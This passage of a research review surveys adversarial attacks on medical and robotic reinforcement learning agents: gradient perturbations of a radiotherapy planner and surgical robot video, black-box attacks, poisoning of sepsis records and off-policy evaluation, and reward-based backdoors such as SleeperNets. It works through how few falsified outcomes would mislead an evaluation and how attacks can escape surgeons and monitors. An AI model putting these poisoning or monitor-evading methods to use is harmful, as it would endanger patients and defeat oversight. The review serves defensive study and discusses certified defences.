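Abrar and colleagues assumed an adversary who has the trained network and can alter the 300 numbers. They applied the fast gradient sign method to the new agent and to their earlier one, a deep Q-network, which estimates a value for each action and takes the action with the highest. They attacked each agent once on each of 30 plans at three perturbation sizes.

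| Largest change to any input | New agent: successful attacks | Deep Q-network: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| 0.01 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 0.1 | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

An attack appears to count as successful if it changed the agent's top-ranked action. In one case, a change of 0.001 made no visible difference to the curves. The deep Q-network would have lowered the dose threshold for the rectum and raised the plan's score from 3 to 4. After the attack, it increased the weight on the rectum instead, and the score fell to 2.26. The new agent kept its original choice for the same plan and raised the score to 5.

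The difference comes largely from the gap between each agent's scores for its top two actions. The new agent assigns a probability to each action, and its top two probabilities differed by an average of 67 percentage points. The deep Q-network's top two values differed by only about 7%, and the smallest perturbation lowered the top value by an average of 18.6%.

Changing an agent's action does not necessarily harm a patient. Whatever settings the agent picks, the team's planning software requires at least 95% of the target volume to receive the prescribed dose. A misled agent could therefore expose the bladder and rectum to more radiation or leave hot spots in the target, but it could not leave most of the tumour undertreated. Each attack also altered only one decision in a process that can involve 20, so the experiment does not show how much a sustained attack could worsen a finished plan.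 A clinician who checked the true curves would have a chance to reject a bad plan.

### Why a near-zero gradient can mislead a tester

This test could easily have made the deep Q-network look very safe. The network always takes the highest-valued action, so its policy gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. A tiny change to the input nearly always leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the gradient of the loss is almost zero for every input. Where the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the formula gives *x*′ = *x*. The attack then does nothing, and a tester who looked only at the success rate would record 0%.

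Abrar and colleagues avoided this by using the softmax function to convert the network's values into probabilities, with higher values getting higher probabilities. If two actions have values of 2.0 and 1.9, their probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%. A small change to the input shifts these probabilities slightly even when the highest-valued action stays the same, so the gradient again gives the attack a useful direction. With this correction, the attack at 0.01 succeeded on every plan.

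No attack on the new agent succeeded, but that may only mean that the attack was poor. The team used only the one-step method, which they concede may be too weak against a planner that often has several acceptable actions to choose from. The deep Q-network's results also hint at a weakness in the method, because successes against it fell from 30 to 28 when the permitted change grew tenfold, perhaps because the longer step overshot. The new agent is probably more robust than the deep Q-network, but nobody has yet shown how well it would withstand the iterated method or an attack that needs no gradient.

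### Requiring false values to be plausible

The attack on the radiotherapy planner gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage because it could produce impossible dose-volume curves. A real curve can only stay level or fall as the dose rises, since any tissue that receives at least 60 units of dose has also received at least 50. The fast gradient sign method can push neighbouring points in opposite directions, producing a curve that rises. Simple software could reject such a curve, and checks of this kind restrict an attacker to values that could be real.

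Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, built such rules into an attack. The attack targeted AdaptiveFS, a reinforcement learning agent that asks a person up to eight health questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and then predicts whether their risk of dying within four years is high or low. The data came from a US national health survey, so this was again a computer test and involved no treatment.

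Liu wrote 247 rules. Some limit single values, while others require answers to be consistent; for example, a male patient cannot be pregnant. Software corrected any false answers that broke a rule. In one example, the attack lowered a 25-year-old's body mass index from 35 to 18 and the software raised it to 22.5, which reduced the change by about a quarter. In another, the attack changed a male patient's record to say he was pregnant, and the software fully reversed the change.

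The rules' effect on the attack as a whole is harder to judge, because Liu reports no success rate without them. With the rules, the one-step method changed 33.1% of initially correct predictions, averaged over seven perturbation sizes, while the iterated method changed 44.6% and AutoAttack, which combines several methods, changed 64.7%. At the largest size, AutoAttack reached 91.1%, so the rules cannot have lowered its success rate by more than about nine percentage points there. At the smallest size, equivalent to about 1.5 points of body mass index or three years of age, success ranged from 18.4% to 36.5% depending on the method, and the rules may have lowered it by more than that or hardly at all.

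These rules were also looser than they sound. They allowed a fall in body mass index from 35 to 22.5, which means losing more than a third of one's weight, and any doctor who knew the patient would question that. Some of the rules concern blood glucose or blood pressure, neither of which is among the 50 answers the agent used. The paper gives two different figures, 71.4% and 94.2%, for how often the software resolved violations automatically, so its numbers should be treated as approximate. Even so, they make it unlikely that range checks and simple consistency rules would be enough to stop an attacker who knows the model.

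### Altered video on a surgical research robot

Learned surgical policies are not yet in clinical use. On the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, a surgeon at a console controls the instruments by hand. But animal experiments have begun. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that a learned policy completed an appendectomy in three of four live rabbits while sharing control with a person. According to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), the computer scientist Mathias Unberath described a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig.

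Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tested how learned policies behave when someone alters their video input. They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the da Vinci surgical robot, on two tasks. In debridement, the removal of dead or infected tissue from a wound, the gripper had to pick up a piece of foam from a soft, flesh-like phantom and drop it in a container. In suturing, the gripper had to insert a needle into a phantom with a raised wound.

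An experienced operator demonstrated debridement 80 times and suturing 100 times, and the team trained policies to imitate the recordings. Each policy receives a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs seven values that move the arm, wrist and jaws. The team compared three architectures. Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) predicts a short sequence of movements at a time. Diffusion Policy starts from random movements and refines them in stages. π₀ is a larger model that can also take instructions in words.

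The threat model assumes telesurgery, in which the surgeon and patient are in different places and the video travels over a network. The attacker alters the images but not the joint positions or the robot's commands, although the commands could be attacked separately. A disruptive attack maximizes the squared distance ‖*a*′ − *a*‖² between the policy's action *a*′ and the correct action *a*. A steering attack tries to shift the action by a chosen offset *b*, such as a turn of the wrist, by minimizing ‖*a*′ − (*a* + *b*)‖². The surgeon watches the same video, so the changes must also escape the surgeon's notice.

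Jin and colleagues computed the changes in three ways, which differ in what the attacker needs besides the policy's weights:

- **Fixed pattern.** The attacker uses the training recordings to compute one faint pattern in advance, then adds it to every image. It needs no knowledge of the live scene.
- **Frame-by-frame attack.** The attacker reads each live image and runs the iterated gradient method on it.
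- **Photometric attack.** The attacker uses the training recordings to build a small network that alters each live image in a single pass. The changes are larger, but they resemble ordinary shifts in brightness or contrast.

The team ran 620 physical trials, ten for each combination of policy, task and attack. The table combines results from the three policies, so each figure is out of 30.

| Video sent to the policy | Debridement completed | Suturing completed |
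|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25 | 18 |
| Random faint noise | 23 | 17 |
| Disruptive, fixed pattern | 11 | 6 |
| Disruptive, frame by frame | 0 | 0 |
| Disruptive, photometric | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, fixed pattern | 16 | 4 |
| Steering, frame by frame | 2 | 0 |
| Steering, photometric | 1 | 0 |

The policies completed 43 of 60 trials (72%) with unaltered video and 40 of 360 (11%) under attack. Jin and colleagues summarize this as an average 61% reduction in success, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative loss is greater.

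By a standard measure of visual similarity, the random-noise control altered the images about as much as the fixed pattern and the frame-by-frame attack did, yet the policies completed 40 of 60 trials. The damage from those two attacks therefore comes from the direction of the changes, as in the two-input planner. The photometric attack altered some images much more, and the team did not test random lighting changes of the same size, so any strong change in lighting might produce some of its effect.

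ACT and π₀ tended to make the gripper lurch far past its target early in the task, while Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly but built up errors until the gripper missed the foam or held the needle at a bad angle, which could snap it. Performance fell more in suturing than in debridement because a small error in direction is enough to ruin the needle's insertion.

Steering was much less successful than the table suggests, because a steering attack can make the task fail without moving the robot where the attacker wants. The team therefore measured how far the target joint shifted in the chosen direction, as a percentage of its original action. The fixed pattern and the frame-by-frame attack produced average shifts between −1.1% and 0.8%, so they disrupted the task without controlling the motion. The photometric attack produced shifts of 1.9% to 4.6% in debridement but only 0.2% to 0.7% in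 suturing, where the phantom resisted the needle. These shifts apply at every step and can add up, and the team's images show the wrist drifting in the chosen direction. There is strong evidence that an attacker with this access could make the robot fail, but much weaker evidence that they could choose a particular injury.

### How long people took to notice

The team also ran an informal test of human supervision. Nine students from the laboratory, none involved in the project, watched recordings of debridement under disruptive attacks and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They took an average of 1.8 seconds to respond to the frame-by-frame attack, 5.2 seconds to the photometric attack and 6.3 seconds to the fixed pattern. By then, the gripper had strayed from its proper path by about 12 mm in the frame-by-frame and fixed-pattern attacks and 43 mm in the photometric attack.

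The students could spot the frame-by-frame attack because it slowed the video. Computing one altered image took about 0.1 seconds against ACT and about five seconds against Diffusion Policy, whereas the photometric network needed 4 to 20 milliseconds. With the two faster attacks, the students tended to press the key only after the gripper had drifted off the board or missed the foam, so they were noticing the robot's mistake rather than the altered image.

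These times are a rough guide at best. A surgeon would know better than a student what correct movement looks like, but the students had been told to expect something odd and had nothing else to do. They also had only to press a key, while a surgeon would have to stop the robot and take over. Experts can also miss wrong guidance from software. *The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, 2026) summarizes a controlled experiment in which surgeons accepted 43 of 71 incorrect AI suggestions for where to cut.

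### Two defences, and one nobody tried

Jin and colleagues tried two defences on ACT in the debridement task. The less demanding one compresses each image as a JPEG before the policy receives it, which removes fine detail, including much of a faint perturbation. With compression, ACT completed eight of ten trials instead of six under the fixed pattern, a difference that could be chance, and three instead of none under the frame-by-frame attack. It still failed every trial under the photometric attack, probably because compression preserves an image's overall brightness and contrast.

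The other defence was adversarial training, in which engineers include attacked images in the training data and penalize the policy for changing its action in response. The resulting policy completed only three of ten trials with unaltered video, down from nine, so it would be of no use to a surgeon even if attacks barely affected it. Under attack, it completed three trials with the fixed pattern, two with the frame-by-frame attack and none with the photometric one.

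They did not test a safety shield on the robot's movements. A limit on speed or reach might have contained the lurches of ACT and π₀, though a slow drift within the limits would be harder to stop. The shield would also need data other than the video, such as joint positions, because an attacker can design perturbations to fool a monitor too.

### Attacks without access to the model

All three methods require the policy's weights, which a manufacturer would normally keep secret. Liu accepts that this access would be hard to get in practice. Jin and colleagues call their study theoretical for the same reason, though they point out that researchers increasingly publish their policies' weights. They also ran a partial test with less access, computing attacks from ACT's weights and using them on π₀ in the suturing task. The fixed pattern transferred poorly, but the disruptive photometric attack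 still worked. An attacker might therefore need only the weights of a different model trained for the same task.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacking controllers without the weights of any existing policy. Their attacker has 20 recordings of a controller doing its task safely and never sends it trial inputs. They studied general robots, not medical ones, with controllers that had learned to respect safety limits as well as to earn reward.

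From the recordings and from practice in a matching environment, the attacker builds three substitutes. A surrogate policy π stands in for the real controller. A dynamics model *f* predicts the next observation from the present one and an action. A danger score *c* rates how much that next observation differs from those in the safe recordings. For each live observation *o*, the attacker then looks for the small change δ that maximizes

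*c*(*f*(*o*, π(*o* + δ))).

The innermost part of the formula gives the surrogate's action on the altered observation, the next part predicts where that action would lead, and the outermost part estimates how unsafe the result is. Because the attacker owns all three models, they can calculate the gradient and apply the iterated method. They then feed the altered observation to the real controller, hoping it reacts as the surrogate did.

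In simulation, a drone that had never broken its safety limits broke them under attack in an average of 256 out of 300 steps at the largest perturbation tested. Across five simulated car and drone tasks, each tested at three sizes of perturbation, the attack did more damage than random changes in 12 of 15 cases. Recordings from another controller trained for the same task worked about as well as recordings from the controller under attack.

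Someone who tracked only reward could miss unsafe behavior. In one simulated driving task, the average number of speeding steps per run rose from 0.01 to about 12, while the reward, which measured how well the car did its job, fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

Fan and colleagues then tried the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of five under random changes and none of 20 without an attack. When the attacker had the controller's gradients, the robot left the track in all five runs. Losing access to the model therefore weakened the attack only modestly, although five runs is a small number.

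Their best defence was to penalize a controller during training when small changes in its input changed its output a lot. In one car task, the most effective version cut the number of unsafe steps under attack from about 97 to 1. As in the surgical experiment, the defence had a drawback, because this kind of training roughly halved a drone controller's reward when nobody was attacking. Adversarial training was unreliable, and on one drone task it left the controllers more vulnerable than before. Some controllers that drove more slowly committed violations only under the largest perturbation, because they stayed further below the speed limit.

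This answers much of the objection that attackers will lack the model, but it does not apply directly to surgery. Recordings should be available, since da Vinci robots had performed more than 20 million procedures by the end of 2025 and researchers have begun to release large surgical datasets. A matching practice environment is harder to build, because living tissue bleeds, stretches and differs between patients, while a simulated car track is easy to copy. Fan and colleagues did not test what happens when the attacker's practice environment is inaccurate.

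On the wheeled robot, they changed the measured speed and turning rate and the 128 numbers into which software had compressed each camera image, rather than the images themselves. This assumes an attacker inside the robot's perception software, whereas Jin and colleagues' attacker needs only the video link. The receiving computer could block that route by checking that each image came from the camera and had not changed on the way, but this would not stop an attacker who already controlled the computer that processes the images.

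## Corrupted rewards and patient records in learned treatment policies

The attacks described so far give false inputs to a trained controller. An attacker who can change the training data or rewards can instead shape what the controller learns, and does not need to be present when it treats a patient.

Sepsis is a good example because researchers have spent a decade trying to learn its treatment from hospital records. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Patients may later need diuretics to remove the extra fluid, according to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. There is no agreement on how much fluid or vasopressor to give, or when.

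### How a policy learns from past patients

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, took 17,898 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour windows and turned each window into a training record with four parts:

- **State.** 47 numbers describe the patient, including vital signs and laboratory results.
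- **Treatment.** Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible combinations.
- **Reward.** This is zero until the last window, then +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not.
- **Next state.** The same 47 numbers describe the patient four hours later.

Learning from a fixed collection of records like this is called offline reinforcement learning. The team used Q-learning, which estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from giving treatment *a* in state *s* and the best available treatments afterwards. For each record, training moves the estimate towards

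target = *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the treatments *a*′ available there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and a patient survives after 14 windows, which is about the average stay. The target for the last window is 15. Once the network has learned that value, the target for the window before is 14.85, and so on back to about 13.2 for the first window. The recorded outcome therefore affects the estimated value of more than two days of treatment. False survivals tend to spread further back than false deaths because the formula takes the maximum value across treatments. If a false death makes one treatment look bad, the formula uses the next best treatment instead, which hides most of the change. A real network also averages over similar patients, which dilutes the effect of any single record.

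The trained policy will sometimes choose treatments that the doctors did not give, and the records do not show what would have happened next. Trying the policy on patients would expose them to an untested rule, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how well a policy would do. Raghu and colleagues used this method to estimate that their policy, which was not tried on patients, could reduce hospital mortality from 13.7% by up to 3.6%, apparently in percentage points.

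Later work cast doubt on such estimates. The best-known successor is the AI Clinician of 2018, and *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) lists many variants that followed. It also describes a 2019 critique, which found that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. These patients often die whatever doctors do, so common treatments receive consistently low rewards. A rare treatment can look excellent because a few patients who received it happened to survive. Moving a policy to a new setting is also hard. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) reports that when researchers examined whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments, fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

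New policies still appear regularly. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a steroid-dosing policy on one American database and tested it on another. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) extends the approach to language models. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still relies on MIMIC-III records for evaluation because its policy cannot be tried on live patients. Anyone who can alter the records can therefore corrupt both the policy and the main evidence that it is safe.

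### How few outcomes an attacker must change

Suppose 80 of 100 patients survive on treatment A and 70 of 100 survive on treatment B. An attacker who changes 11 of A's survivors to deaths, or 5.5% of the 200 outcomes, leaves A with 69 survivors, so B looks better. The attacker could change 12 outcomes instead, marking six of A's survivors as dead and six of B's deaths as survivors. That gives 74 survivors for A and 76 for B, but overall survival stays at 150 of 200, so a check on total mortality would not detect the changes.

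Rare treatments are easier targets. If only 10 patients received B and 7 survived, changing two deaths to survivals in the records raises B's survival rate to 90%, well above A's. An attacker can thus deliberately create the same problem that the 2019 critique described as arising by chance.

A sepsis policy makes many decisions for each patient, so comparing two groups is not enough. One common method, importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight that reflects how closely the treatment matched what the new policy would have done. For a single decision,

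weight = (probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment) ÷ (probability that the doctors gave it).

The patient's overall weight is the product of the weights for all the decisions. The estimated survival rate is the average of weight × outcome, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. In a group of 100 patients, falsely changing one outcome from 0 to 1 raises the estimate by 1 percentage point if the patient's weight is 1, but by 20 percentage points if the weight is 20.

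A single decision can give a patient a weight of 20 if the new policy always gives a treatment that doctors gave 5% of the time and the patient received it. A similar weight can also build up over many decisions. If doctors made the new policy's preferred choice 80% of the time at each of 14 decisions, a patient whose treatment matched every time has a weight of 1.25¹⁴, or about 23.

An attacker may be able to distort the evaluation by falsifying patient states, without changing any outcomes. Evaluators usually have to estimate the doctors' probabilities from the same records, so false states can change the weights. Suppose 70 of 100 patients survive, every weight starts at 1, and an attacker raises one survivor's weight to 1,000. The estimated survival rate becomes (69 + 1,000) ÷ 100, or 1,069%, which is obviously impossible. Many estimators instead divide by the total of the weights, which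 gives 1,069 ÷ 1,099, or 97%. This limits the error but also makes the false estimate more believable.

### Poisoned off-policy evaluation

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, tested how far an attacker could shift off-policy estimates of a policy's value. They assumed that the attacker has the records, the policy under evaluation and full knowledge of the evaluation method. They consider this level of access realistic in healthcare, where researchers often publish models and data so that others can check them.

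Finding the most damaging set of records by trial and error would mean repeating the evaluation for an enormous number of combinations, so the study used influence functions instead. A record's influence is the rate at which the final estimate changes as that record changes, both directly and through any model that the evaluator fits to the data. For small changes, the shifts from different records add up, as they did for the 48 glucose readings.

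Moving a record by 0.1 shifts the estimate by 0.4 if the record's influence is 4, but by only 0.05 if its influence is 0.5. The attacker ranks the records by the size of their influence, picks the top few per cent and moves each as far as the limit allows in the harmful direction. This attack uses the same gradient method as the one against the radiotherapy planner, but applies it to stored data.

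Two of the five test problems were medical, and both used simulated patients. The cancer data had 500 patients, with 30 decisions per patient about whether to give chemotherapy. The HIV data had 1,000 patients, with 50 decisions per patient about which of four treatments to give. The attack changed only the patients' recorded states, not their treatments or rewards.

The table gives the error in the policy's estimated value as a percentage of the original estimate. For the HIV results, the attack altered 5% of the data. For the cancer results, the paper gives the share of data altered only as "1.0", which could mean 1% or 100%.

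| Estimator | How it works | HIV error | Cancer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimization | Fits a model of future reward, without weights | 334% | 0.9–1.0% |
| Weighted doubly robust | Combines that model with weights | 118% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | Weights each reward separately | 1.6% | 9.0–10.7% |
| Consistent per-decision importance sampling | As above, but divides by the total weight | 0.2% | 0.5–0.6% |
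| Weighted importance sampling | Weights each patient's total reward and divides by the total weight | 0.006% | 0.7% |

The HIV attack was designed to lower the estimate, so it could have led evaluators to reject a good policy. The cancer attack was designed to raise the estimate, which is more dangerous, but it caused much smaller errors.

Estimators that divide by the total weight resisted the attack best in both medical tests, but one of them, weighted importance sampling, had an error of 100% on a simulated driving task. The doubly robust estimator did badly on the HIV test. Its name refers to protection against unintentional errors in either of its two models, not deliberate attacks. The 2017 sepsis estimate used a closely related method.

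In the HIV results above, the policy that generated the data chose actions at random 5% of the time and otherwise followed the policy under evaluation. When Lobo and colleagues raised the random share to 25%, the doubly robust error grew from 118% to 1,489%. Real doctors may differ from a learned policy by more than that. The policies that differ most from current practice could offer the most benefit, but some evaluation methods would also be easiest to corrupt when applied to them.

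Each altered record could move by half the typical distance between two patient states in the dataset, which is more than "small perturbation" suggests. Random changes of the same size caused no significant error. Standard software for finding unusual data did not reliably separate altered records from genuine ones. One method caught every altered cancer record but also flagged 26% of the genuine ones, so if 5% of records were altered, about five out of six of its warnings would be false. Another method caught only 2% of the altered cancer records and 8% of the altered HIV records.

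### Poisoning the rewards

In Lobo and colleagues' experiments, the policy stayed fixed, but an attacker who alters rewards before training can make the learner prefer a bad policy. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) introduces an attack that requires no knowledge of which learning algorithm the victim will use, but does require the whole dataset.

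The attacker first reverses the sign of every reward and trains on the result to get the worst policy the data allow. The attacker then trains on the true rewards, and trains again with the best actions penalized, to get a set of good policies. Next, the attacker raises the rewards for actions close to the bad policy's choices and lowers them for actions close to those of the good policies. A victim who trains on the altered data learns to favour the wrong actions.

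Xu and colleagues tested only simulated walking robots, not a medical controller. Across six combinations of dataset and algorithm, the total score fell from 488 to 331. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random, which requires the same total amount of change, reduced it only to 414. Offline learners have some natural resistance because most stay close to actions already in the records. If the records contain only reasonable treatments, false rewards can make the learner choose the worst of them but will rarely lead it to a treatment no doctor ever gave.

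Reversing 30% of outcomes at random would be conspicuous in sepsis data, because it would raise the recorded mortality in the 2017 data from about 14% to 35%. To avoid notice, an attacker would need to make far fewer changes or balance false deaths with false survivals, as in the example above. The robot experiments do not show how well either approach would work on patient records.

### Backdoors

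To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to make the harmful action look best when the trigger is present and leave the policy's behavior otherwise unchanged. Ordinary testing may never reveal the backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger.

Early attacks used fixed rewards to steer the learner, such as +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. This can fail when another action leads to a more valuable state. Suppose the chosen action leads to a state worth 0, another leads to a state worth 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. The chosen action then has a total value of 1 and the other has −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, so the learner prefers the other action.

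*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) removed this problem by subtracting the discounted future value from the reward whenever the trigger is present. The chosen action still totals 1, while the other now totals 0 − 4.5 + 4.5 = 0. A matching correction to the previous step's reward keeps the trigger from affecting normal behaviour. The attacker makes these changes on the computer that runs the training, after each practice run finishes and its rewards are known.

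The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all six test environments: two video games, car racing, highway merging, a simulated robot car and bitcoin trading. Without the trigger, the attacked policies scored at least 96.5% as well as clean ones. In bitcoin trading, the attacker had to alter only 0.0006% of the training observations. None of the environments was medical, but the research insulin controllers described earlier also learned by practising in a simulator. The altered rewards can be very large, so a developer checking for extreme values might notice them. Rathbun and colleagues also recommend training on isolated computers.

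*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on safe reinforcement learning that works without false rewards. In safe reinforcement learning, a policy must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The attacker is a company that trains the policy for someone else or offers it for download. It trains one safe policy and one unsafe policy, then changes the loss function of a third. The third policy learns to copy the unsafe policy and avoid the safe one's choices when a trigger is present, and to do the reverse at other times.

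The tests used simulated robots, again not a medical controller, and the robots had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases. With the vases in place, the average cost in one case rose from 22.9 to 55.2, above the limit of 25, while the reward rose slightly. Of 45 combinations of robot, algorithm and attack frequency, 40 met the team's criteria for both harm and concealment. However, these criteria apply to averages, and costs varied so much between runs that many runs without the trigger probably exceeded the limit too.

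The attack closest to the sepsis setting is *CS-GBA*, because it changes only a fixed set of records and never touches the training. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, altered 5% of the records in three ways:

- **State.** They set one measurement to its 95th percentile and left related measurements unchanged. Each value is normal by itself, but the combination is odd. A rough medical equivalent is one high blood test in a patient whose related tests are all normal.
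- **Action.** They replaced the recorded action with a harmful one close enough to the original that a cautious learner would still consider it.
- **Reward.** They gave the harmful action a high reward.

Records were also selected for alteration by their temporal-difference error, the gap between the Q-learning target and the current estimate. Records with a large error change the policy most during training.

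This attack, too, was tested only on simulated walking robots, three in all, and not on a medical system. On one robot, the poisoned policy scored 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step. When the altered records were chosen at random, the triggered score was 2,972, so most of the damage came from how the attack selected records. The score also recovered to 3,166 when the trigger appeared only at every twentieth step. Altering 10% of the records instead of 5% cut another robot's score without the trigger from 1,941 to 937, a drop that would have exposed the attack.

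In the 2017 sepsis data, 5% would be roughly 13,000 of about 260,000 four-hour windows, so an attacker would need automated access to the database. Typing a few false entries at a bedside would not be enough. Unlike the robots' triggers, a medical trigger based on an unusual combination of test results could occur naturally, so the backdoor might harm a patient whom the attacker never chose.

### Guarantees against poisoned records

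Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that holds for any poisoning up to a stated amount. *COPA*, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), was the first practical defence of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. It splits the records into groups, trains a separate policy on each group, and chooses each action by a vote among the policies. In a hospital, all the records from one patient's stay would go into the same group, so adding or deleting one patient could corrupt only one policy. Replacing a patient could corrupt two, because it counts as one deletion and one addition.

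Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote for one dose and 15 for another. Corrupting one policy can move its vote from the first dose to the second, which narrows the gap of 20 by two. Nine corrupted policies leave the vote at 26 to 24, and a tenth makes it a tie. The chosen dose is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if up to nine patients are added or deleted, or up to four are replaced, whatever the false records contain.

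The main drawback is that each policy learns from less data. Splitting the 2017 sepsis patients into 50 groups would leave about 358 in each, of whom about 46 died. Some treatment combinations would rarely appear in a group of that size.

*COPA* has other limits. It requires a fixed list of possible actions, which suits the 25 sepsis treatments but not a pump that can deliver any rate. Its guarantee on total reward assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true of patients. For each action, it guarantees only that poisoning will not change the choice, which may still be a bad one. Wu and colleagues tested it on two video games and a driving simulator. They also warn that its guarantees fail if the attacker can change the training algorithm, so it offers no protection from a dishonest company that trains the policy.

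A newer defence uses differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this also limits what a poisoner can achieve. For a reward between 0 and a maximum of *b*,

reward after poisoning ≥ *e*^(−ε) × (clean reward − *b*δ).

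Here ε and δ measure how much the altered records can affect training, and the guarantee weakens as more records are altered. If ε is 0.69 and δ is close to zero, the policy keeps at least half of its reward. The method also works with continuous doses and unpredictable outcomes. It covers attackers who interfere during data collection, when one change affects everything that follows, and attackers who alter individual records afterwards.

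In the video game Freeway, Liu and colleagues could guarantee at least half the reward with about 7% of the recorded games poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. These figures overstate the improvement. The *COPA* figure presumably comes from a larger dataset, since 0.008% of Liu and colleagues' 976 recorded games is less than one game. It also applies to individual, shortened games, while theirs is an average over full games. Their direct comparison of chosen actions is fairer. At similar scores, the new method tolerated an average of 58.7 poisoned games in Freeway, compared with 10.1 for *COPA*, but only 7.6 compared with 6.6 in the game Breakout. The noise added by the new method reduced the Freeway score from 20.1 to 16.6 even without an attack.

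A guarantee of keeping half the reward would be useless in intensive care, though it may be respectable in a video game. If the reward were 1 for survival and 0 for death, a policy with 86% survival would be guaranteed only 43%. The formula also needs the clean policy's reward, which Liu and colleagues measured by playing 500 games. A hospital cannot do that with patients, so it would have to estimate the reward from records, and corrupted records could make the estimate wrong.

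*A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* describes a sepsis policy trained with differential privacy to protect patients' privacy. It is an open question whether the noise in that policy would also give a useful guarantee against poisoning.

### Who could change the data

An intruder or a dishonest employee with write access to a hospital database could change test results, recorded doses or outcomes. A shared research database would be a more valuable target because so much research depends on it. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), for example, uses a simulator trained to imitate MIMIC-III. A corrupted copy of MIMIC-III could bias a policy, its evaluation and the simulator in the same direction, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the policy works. Checking the policy on a second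 database, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a better safeguard because an attacker would have to corrupt both.

**Data suppliers.** Xu and colleagues' main example of an attacker is a dishonest third party that provides the training data. A supplier can prepare the changes without time pressure and doesn't have to break through any security. The buyer could compare a sample with the original hospital records, which should reveal widespread changes but could easily miss a few well-chosen ones. If 11 of 200 outcomes are false, a random check of 20 has about a 30% chance of finding none.

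In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own patients and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This protects privacy but prevents other hospitals from inspecting the records. A dishonest or compromised hospital could falsify the rewards for all of its patients, while *COPA* can tolerate corruption in only a few patients' records. Giving each hospital one vote, instead of mixing patients from all of them, might limit the damage to that hospital's vote. None of the attacks or defences described here was tested in federated learning.

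A device that updates its policy during use calculates rewards from its own sensor readings, so an attacker can corrupt the rewards by falsifying those readings, without access to a database. Suppose an insulin dose lowers a patient's glucose to 60 mg/dL but the attacker makes the sensor report 112. On Huang and colleagues' risk index, a reading of 60 scores about 13.6 and a reading of 112 scores almost zero. The device would record a harmful dose as nearly perfect and become more likely to repeat it. Ending the false readings would not undo what it had learned. Fixed dose limits, such as those in GlucOS, can contain the damage, and a manufacturer could also keep an earlier version of the policy to restore.

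## GlucOS: an insulin system built to survive a malicious model

Certified defences limit how much a corrupted record can change a policy. Engineers can also assume that the policy is already malicious and limit what it can do to the patient. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in an automated insulin delivery system built at the University of California, Davis. Users can choose any dosing model, including an unchecked neural network, and the rest of the system is meant to keep them safe if the model is malicious.

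GlucOS is an iPhone app that works with a commercial Dexcom glucose sensor and an Omnipod insulin pump. It follows an earlier design, described in *Security, extensibility, and redundancy in the Metabolic Operating System* (2023), that separated a simple core from less critical functions. Venugopalan and colleagues revised the GlucOS paper in October 2025. According to Samuel King, one of the designers, it appeared at MobiSys, a mobile computing conference, in 2026. The 2024 and 2025 versions differ in a few ways that affect security.

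### What the design trusts

In the 2024 threat model, the attacker controls either the learned model or the pump driver, the software that turns a dose command into messages for the pump. A malicious model can order any dose at any time. It may contain a backdoor, or it may be a model without one whose inputs an attacker influences. In the team's example of the second case, a restaurant serves a calculated amount of carbohydrate so that accurate glucose readings lead the model to order the wrong dose.

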